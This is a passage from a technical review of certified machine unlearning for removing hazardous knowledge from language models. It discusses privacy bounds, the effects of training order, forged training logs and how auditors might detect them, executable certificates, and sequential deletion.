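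The developer only has to retrain from the first step that used a deleted document, but with a large forget set this step comes very early. If a model sees every document once in random order, the first of 24,453 forgotten documents appears on average after about 0.004% of the run. The developer then has to repeat nearly the whole run, which takes almost as much compute as retraining from scratch.

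A company might instead certify deletions in batches as it finds more hazardous documents. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* proves that k batches multiply ε by k if the method stores only the model and leaves it unchanged when there is nothing to delete. After the first batch, the model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without those documents, and the proof treats unlearning the second batch as post-processing of that model. With ε = 0.1 per batch, ten batches give ε = 1 and fifty give ε = 5. Over those fifty batches, δ grows from 0.00001 to about 0.014.

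Koloskova and colleagues certify the whole forget set at once. Their formula requires the same amount of noise for one document as for 24,453, because clipping limits how far apart the two sets of starting weights can be, regardless of the number of documents.

That noise has to be large enough for the worst case. The simplest method of this kind, which Koloskova and colleagues use as a baseline, clips the weights and adds noise once. With a clipping length of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 9.7. The whole weight vector has a length of at most 1, so very little of the trained model would survive. Noisy fine-tuning spreads the noise over many steps, but it led to the collapse in accuracy that Dolgova and Stich found in larger networks.

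For convex losses, *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* puts the deletion capacity of a method that stores only the model at order

nεα / √(d · log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of training records, d the number of weights and α the permitted error on new data. No such method can do better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, we can work out how much training data a model with seven billion weights would need for the deletion of 24,453 documents. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and α = 0.01, it would need about 700 billion training records. O'Brien's models trained on 550 billion tokens, and a document usually contains hundreds of tokens or more. Language models aren't convex, so this is only a rough indication of the scale.

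### Altered images and residual knowledge

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) argue that certified models can keep traces of deleted data that the certificates miss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs and used several methods to make it forget half the images in one class. For comparison, they retrained the network without those images. They then made 100 copies of each deleted image, added faint random noise to each, and counted how many copies each model classified correctly.

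Their measure, residual knowledge, is the unlearned model's success rate at recognizing an altered image divided by the retrained model's. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognizes the image more often. For a network unlearned with noisy gradient descent, over 7% of the deleted images had a ratio above 1 when the noise added to the images was about 0.03, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The share peaked at 9.3% with fainter noise.

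This seems to conflict with post-processing, because altering an image and reading the model's answer is a way of processing the model. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee survives any processing. But their tests compare individual models, so, like Alkhatib's comparison, they can't check a claim about probabilities.

Suppose that 60% of retrained models and 60% of unlearned models recognize a certain altered image. The two kinds are then equally likely to recognize it, as a certificate requires. But if we take one model of each kind at random, there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that the unlearned one recognizes the image and the retrained one doesn't. Two retrained models would differ in this way just as often. Exact unlearning makes the distributions of the two kinds identical, but Hsu and colleagues treat it as if it made the individual models identical. They don't report a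 comparison between two retrained models with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much of the 7% is ordinary variation.

The networks Hsu and colleagues tested may not have had a meaningful certificate. Noisy gradient descent provides a guarantee only under certain conditions, such as a smooth loss, and they give no ε for these networks.

Their other results also make residual memory a less likely explanation. At a noise level of about 0.03, the unlearned model got 91% of the altered images wrong, compared with 27% for the retrained model. So the unlearned model usually recognized the deleted images less well than a model that had never seen them, which suggests that unlearning damaged the model more generally.

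The two models could also be told apart on unaltered images. They disagreed on 18.4% of the original deleted images, and the unlearned model got only 13.6% of all the deleted images wrong, so on at least 4.8% it must have been right where the retrained model was wrong. Hsu and colleagues give no residual knowledge value for unaltered images, probably because the ratio is undefined when the retrained model's success rate is zero.

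They also offer a proof that some disagreement is inevitable even with a certificate. The proof concerns models that one procedure is more than e^(2ε) times as likely to produce as the other. Their lemma shows that such models occur with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but the proof treats this upper limit as the actual probability. Exact unlearning satisfies the certificate for every ε and δ and never produces such models, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if the proof were valid, such models would occur with a probability of only about 0.003% for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which is far too small to explain the 7%.

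The relearning times in the same study are more relevant to a company's claim about hazardous knowledge. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned each model until its loss on the forget set was within 5% of the original model's, and the table gives the average number of epochs this took over three runs. Plain fine-tuning means further training on the retain set, and the noisy version adds random noise to each step.

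| Test | Retrained | Plain fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, half of one class | 17.3 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10, all of one class | 12.7 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Small five-class set, half of one class | 3.3 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Small five-class set, all of one class | 1.0 | over 30 | 12.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy models relearned at roughly the same speed as the retrained ones, while the plain models relearned almost at once. We would expect this if noise had removed most of what the network had learned from the deleted images, but the noisy version also used a higher learning rate and fewer epochs. The pattern doesn't hold on the small dataset, where noisy models relearned faster than retrained ones in one test and much more slowly in the other. The results also varied widely between runs. For example, the figure of 20.7 epochs in the first row has a standard deviation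 of 14.6.

A valid certificate with a small ε would rule out large differences in relearning speed between the unlearned and retrained models, in either direction. Hsu and colleagues' own method, RURK, trains a model not to recognize altered copies of the deleted images. In the first test, the RURK model had not relearned the deleted images after 30 epochs, while the retrained model took 17.3 on average. If that difference persisted over many runs, RURK could not have a certificate with a small ε, even though a company worried about weapons would prefer the slower relearning.

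## Can a certificate be obtained and checked for a large language model?

A certificate helps a regulator only if the developer can obtain one for a model trained in the usual way and someone else can check it. Both are difficult for language models because developers train them in several stages, often starting from another company's model, and do so on private computers that outsiders can't inspect.

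### Training in stages

Developers typically train a language model on general text, then on instructions with good answers, and then perhaps on mathematics and on refusing harmful requests. Two developers who use the same data in different orders get different models. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when both developers apply the same "local" unlearning method, which computes its updates from the forget set alone. The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training updates so that the model gets worse on the forget set.

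Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on the forget set is w². With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent adds 0.1w to the weight, which multiplies it by 1.1. If two training orders left w at 1.0 and 1.1, the gap of 0.1 between them also grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps the gap is about 11.7, so no single retrained reference can be close to both models.

Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than records, trained in two stages. If the two models' weights initially differ by Δ, then after t steps they differ by

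(I + M)^t Δ, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and X is the table of the k forget records. In directions that the forget records don't involve, the gap stays the same. In the others it grows exponentially, and so does the difference between the two models' predictions. Eventually at least one of the models must miss the reference by more than any tolerance the developer has set.

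The theorem alone is weak evidence against careful unlearning, because gradient ascent on a squared loss ruins almost any model if it runs long enough. By step 50, the two weights in the example are about 117 and 129, and neither is near a sensible reference. Developers stop much earlier, so Yu and colleagues tested whether real language models diverge within a single pass through the forget set.

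Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals, which was a convenient test but would be a bad idea in a product. This is a good design because removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in all four cases, so each model has only one retrained reference to match.

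For the larger models, unlearning's effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. When the 14-billion-weight Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent, its accuracy fell by 22.5 points if the refusals had come third and rose by 5.9 if they had come first. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. The experiments show that some of these models must differ from the reference, but not which ones or by how much, because Yu and colleagues never trained the reference.

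The order of training also affected whether unlearning extended to paraphrases. In another test, a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned two wordings of the same unsafe answers, along with refusals, in six different orders, then unlearned one wording. The other wording also faded in two of the orders but survived in four. A developer who unlearns one description of a dangerous method would want every paraphrase removed too, and in this test the unlearning method alone didn't determine whether that happened.

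None of this rules out certificates. Yu and colleagues say their theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified procedures that assume more access to the model or data. They name the methods of Guo, Neel, Ullah, Koloskova and Basaran as falling outside it. Koloskova's noisy fine-tuning avoids the problem because its proof holds for any starting weights within the clipping limit, so the order of training doesn't matter. However, the noise that hides the training history also ruins accuracy in larger networks.

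Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can match retraining using only the forget set and without information about how the model was trained. A company that adapts someone else's open model without access to the retain set or the training history would therefore have to give up on matching retraining and perhaps certify the model's outputs instead.

### Forged records

If a developer says it retrained a model without the forget set, an auditor could ask for the training log, which lists the weights after every step and the records in every mini-batch. The auditor could then repeat some of the steps and check that the weights match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest developer could pass this check without retraining anything.

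The trick works because a training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model estimates the average of its data. A batch containing 1 and 9 pulls the estimate towards 5, and so does a batch containing 4 and 6. A developer asked to delete the 9 can replace the first batch with the second in the training log and leave the weights unchanged. Every step in the log still passes verification, and the log no longer contains the 9.

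In a neural network the match is only approximate, but larger batches make it closer. If single gradients have a total variance of σ² around their mean, the average over b records lies further than r from that mean with probability at most σ²/(br²). For σ = 1 and r = 0.1, this bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 records and 1% for 10,000. Most large batches therefore produce nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any error tolerance above zero that an auditor sets, successful forgeries exist for a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data.

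They also built a forgery for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches that didn't contain the deleted image and kept the closest match. The error in the weights fell below 0.0001, and to about 0.000001 with suitably large batches.

For a large forget set, this search would take more computing than honestly retraining the model. O'Brien's strong filter removed about 8% of the training documents, and practically every batch of 1,000 documents would contain some of them. A search that tries 100 candidates per batch would take about 100 times as much computing as retraining. A developer might still do it to keep the knowledge, but not to save money. Hiding a small forget set that appears in few batches takes less computing.

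Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. If training with or without the forget set can produce the same weights, an auditor cannot tell from the weights which happened. Ullah's exact method leads to the same conclusion without any forgery, because it usually leaves the model unchanged after a deletion. An honest developer whose check passed and a dishonest one who ignored the request could therefore publish identical files.

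Thudi and colleagues go further and call it incorrect to define unlearning by closeness to a retrained model. Their objection, like Alkhatib's, is fair against methods that aim only for similar weights, but not against (ε,δ) certificates, because rewriting a log doesn't change the probabilities they compare. Forging does mean that nobody can check the certificate by examining one finished model. As Thudi and colleagues say of certified methods, someone also has to verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

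An auditor who has retrained models can at least look for differences between them and the unlearned model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* frames this as a game in which an adversary receives either an unlearned or a retrained model and guesses which it is. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the adversary beat all four unlearning methods tested, including one with a certificate. Beating a certified method doesn't by itself show that its certificate is false, because with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the certificate allows an adversary to guess correctly up to 73% of the time.

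### How an auditor could respond

One answer to Thudi is that forgeries leave detectable errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how closely an auditor can reproduce an honest training step. The match is rarely perfect, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest discrepancy in reproducing an honest step was about 0.000001. Forgeries that had to replace a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times larger, so an auditor who knew the normal discrepancy would catch them.

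That margin may not carry over to language models. It was smallest with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to train them. When a forger had to replace only one record in a batch of 100, the forgery's error was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in honest training. The largest network in the study also had fewer than six million weights.

Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor should accept no discrepancy, because the same hardware, software and random seeds should reproduce every number exactly. Suliman and colleagues later confirmed exact reproduction on a single type of processor with automatic tuning turned off, but found an error of about 0.000001 between two types of processor. An auditor without the developer's hardware therefore has to pick a tolerance, and basing it on their own machine could lead them to reject an honest developer's log.

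*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that forgery is hard. Under certain assumptions about the data, the chance that a randomly drawn record reproduces a given gradient is vanishingly small. The result does not cover records engineered to reproduce the gradient, which a dishonest developer would have a strong incentive to create.

Even if nobody could forge the logs, each auditor who received them would add to the risk of a leak, because a log of the original training run would contain the hazardous documents and many versions of the model that had learned from them. The logs would also be large, though a large company could store them. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so a log that saves a copy at each of 100,000 steps takes 1.4 petabytes.

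A developer could avoid handing over the log by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an outsider that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing the data or the weights. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation of this general kind as the way forward. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. *ZK-APEX* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for approximate unlearning.

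Such a proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data. Otherwise, a developer could depart from the certified procedure by redrawing the noise until it got a model with the abilities it preferred. The proof would also apply only to the listed records, so a developer could retrain on close paraphrases of the forgotten papers and still prove that it hadn't used the papers themselves.

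### From a theorem to a file

Even an honest developer who runs the right algorithm may release a model that the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Rounding errors inside the unlearning computation can weaken an (ε,δ) certificate, and they build up over many deletions. The certificate can't be weakened by rounding the finished model, since that is post-processing.

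Suppose a system stores the total of its records to three significant digits. The total is 1,000,000, and the developer deletes ten records worth 400 each. The first deletion gives 999,600, which rounds back to 1,000,000, and the same happens with the other nine. The stored total is still 1,000,000, but it should be 996,000. If the developer checks the model against the stored total, they won't detect the error, because both contain it.

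*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ExecCert, a program that examines the actual file before release and approves it only if it can prove that the file meets a condition fixed in advance. Where the unlearning method already has a computable limit, such as Guo's budget for the leftover slope, ExecCert calculates an upper bound that includes rounding errors. With this bound, the developer of Guo's digit classifier has to retrain up to four deletions earlier, for example at the 273rd deletion instead of the 277th.

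ExecCert can also bound the distance between the file and the exact retrained weights without retraining. In ridge regression, the retrained weights θ solve Hθ = B, where H and B are totals over the retained records, with the penalty included in H. If the file contains the weights w, and P is an approximate inverse of H, then

‖w − θ‖ ≤ ‖P(B − Hw)‖ / (1 − ‖I − PH‖),

provided that ‖I − PH‖ is below 1. With a single weight, H = 4 and B = 12, the exact answer is 3. If the file contains 2.9 and P is 0.24, the numerator is 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 and the denominator is 0.96, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the error. With many weights the bound is usually looser. ExecCert rounds every quantity in the cautious direction and keeps track of how far the stored totals may have drifted from the true ones.

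Zhao and colleagues showed that the drift matters in practice with a stress test on small classifiers attached to frozen networks, storing the totals as 32-bit numbers. Of 9,000 outputs, 1,703 were too far from the retrained weights. A check against the stored totals approved all 1,703, while ExecCert approved none of them. ExecCert was also overcautious, approving only 4,838 of the 7,293 good outputs on its first check. With 64-bit storage, all 9,000 outputs were good and ExecCert approved them all.

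The paper's largest test of ExecCert used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights. The researchers froze the model and trained only a linear layer of 3,073 weights on top of it, using data about the safety of answers. They replayed seven streams of 1,000 deletions each. ExecCert approved the layer at all 21 checkpoints taken from three of the streams, typically in about a second. Across all seven streams, it could guarantee that about 95% of the layer's decisions on a fixed set of inputs matched those of a retrained layer.

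As with Guo's film reviews, the certificate covers only the small layer, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to retraining doesn't establish semantic forgetting. The method is also hard to extend to the language model underneath. ExecCert maintains about 450 megabytes of data for 3,073 weights, and that amount grows with the square of the number of weights, so seven billion weights would need about two billion terabytes.

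Number formats can also make a condition impossible to meet. In one of the tests, no bfloat16 file could come close enough to the retrained weights, whatever method produced it, but a file in another 16-bit format with finer steps could. This limit applies to a required distance from the retrained weights, not to an (ε,δ) certificate.

ExecCert is meant for a developer who trusts its own computation. Zhao and colleagues present it as a complement to cryptographic proofs, which are for outsiders who don't trust the developer. A regulator would need both kinds of evidence.

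### Deleting again and again

A developer is unlikely to find every hazardous document at once, so deletions may come one after another. Each deletion then starts from the slightly wrong weights left by the previous one, and the errors can accumulate. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) work out how many Newton steps each deletion needs to keep these errors under control.

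The answer depends on whether the developer keeps an unpublished, noise-free copy of the weights, as in Neel's basic method, and on what the certificate covers. Certifying each release separately may be enough if nobody can compare versions, but someone with several versions could learn more from the differences between them.

| What the developer keeps | Steps to certify each release | Steps to certify all releases together |
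|---|---|---|
| An unpublished copy | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published weights | 2 | 3 |

Few steps are enough because a Newton step reduces a small error very quickly. Shang and colleagues ran logistic regressions with 1,200 records and 300 weights, then deleted 300 records one at a time while keeping only the published weights. In the version that certifies all releases together, the last deletion started from weights on average 3,347 times the permitted distance from the retrained ones. One step reduced this to 139 times the permitted distance, and the final weights were well within the limit.

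The theorem allows the developer to delete any fixed share of the records this way, if there are enough records to begin with. For similar models, Pandey's proof covers only a single batch of far fewer than 32 records out of a million. Correcting the weights after every deletion therefore allows many more deletions, but the developer must repeat the computation each time. Shang and colleagues also avoid storing the Hessian by using a method that needs only its product with a given vector, but their proof requires convex models and data drawn from a normal distribution.

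Certifying all releases together also requires more noise, in proportion to the square root of the number of deletions, so 100 deletions need ten times as much noise as one. This is unavoidable with open weights, because anyone can keep every version.

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) keeps the noise from growing by changing the comparison. It compares the current model with the one that would exist if only the latest group of deleted records had never been in the data, rather than with one retrained without any of the deleted records. In this counterfactual, the developer still trains on the earlier groups and then deletes them. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the noise then stays below a fixed level however many deletion requests arrive.

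They tested this on handwritten digits from 2,480 people, using a logistic regression on top of a frozen image network. Each of 100 requests removed all of one person's digits, with ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 88.4% before any deletion. Accuracy averaged 87.4% with 51 correction steps per request and 81.0% with five. The better of two versions trained with differential privacy reached 79.6%.

The new comparison is valid only if the requests are independent, as when unrelated people leave a service. Benarroch and colleagues tested dependent requests by splitting one artificial user's records across several requests and certifying each separately. The certificate should have limited an attacker to about 56% accuracy in guessing whether the user had ever been in the data. With eight requests, the attack reached a level that corresponds to about 67%. The attack stayed within the certified limit for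 an ordinary user, so this result is a worst case.

Hazardous documents are close to that worst case, because many of them teach the same thing. If a company deletes virology papers in ten batches, the certificate for the tenth compares the model with one that trained on the other nine batches and then unlearned them. A claim about hazardous knowledge needs a comparison with a model that never saw any of the deleted data, and as Benarroch and colleagues point out, the separate certificates don't combine to give that comparison. The certificates also require the developer to withdraw each old version of the model when the next appears, which is impossible with open weights.

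Neither theorem covers deletions that depend on the models already released. Shang and colleagues leave such deletions to future work, and Benarroch and colleagues assume they don't occur. But a careful developer would make them. After unlearning, the developer would test the released model for hazardous knowledge, then delete whatever documents seemed to explain the failures.
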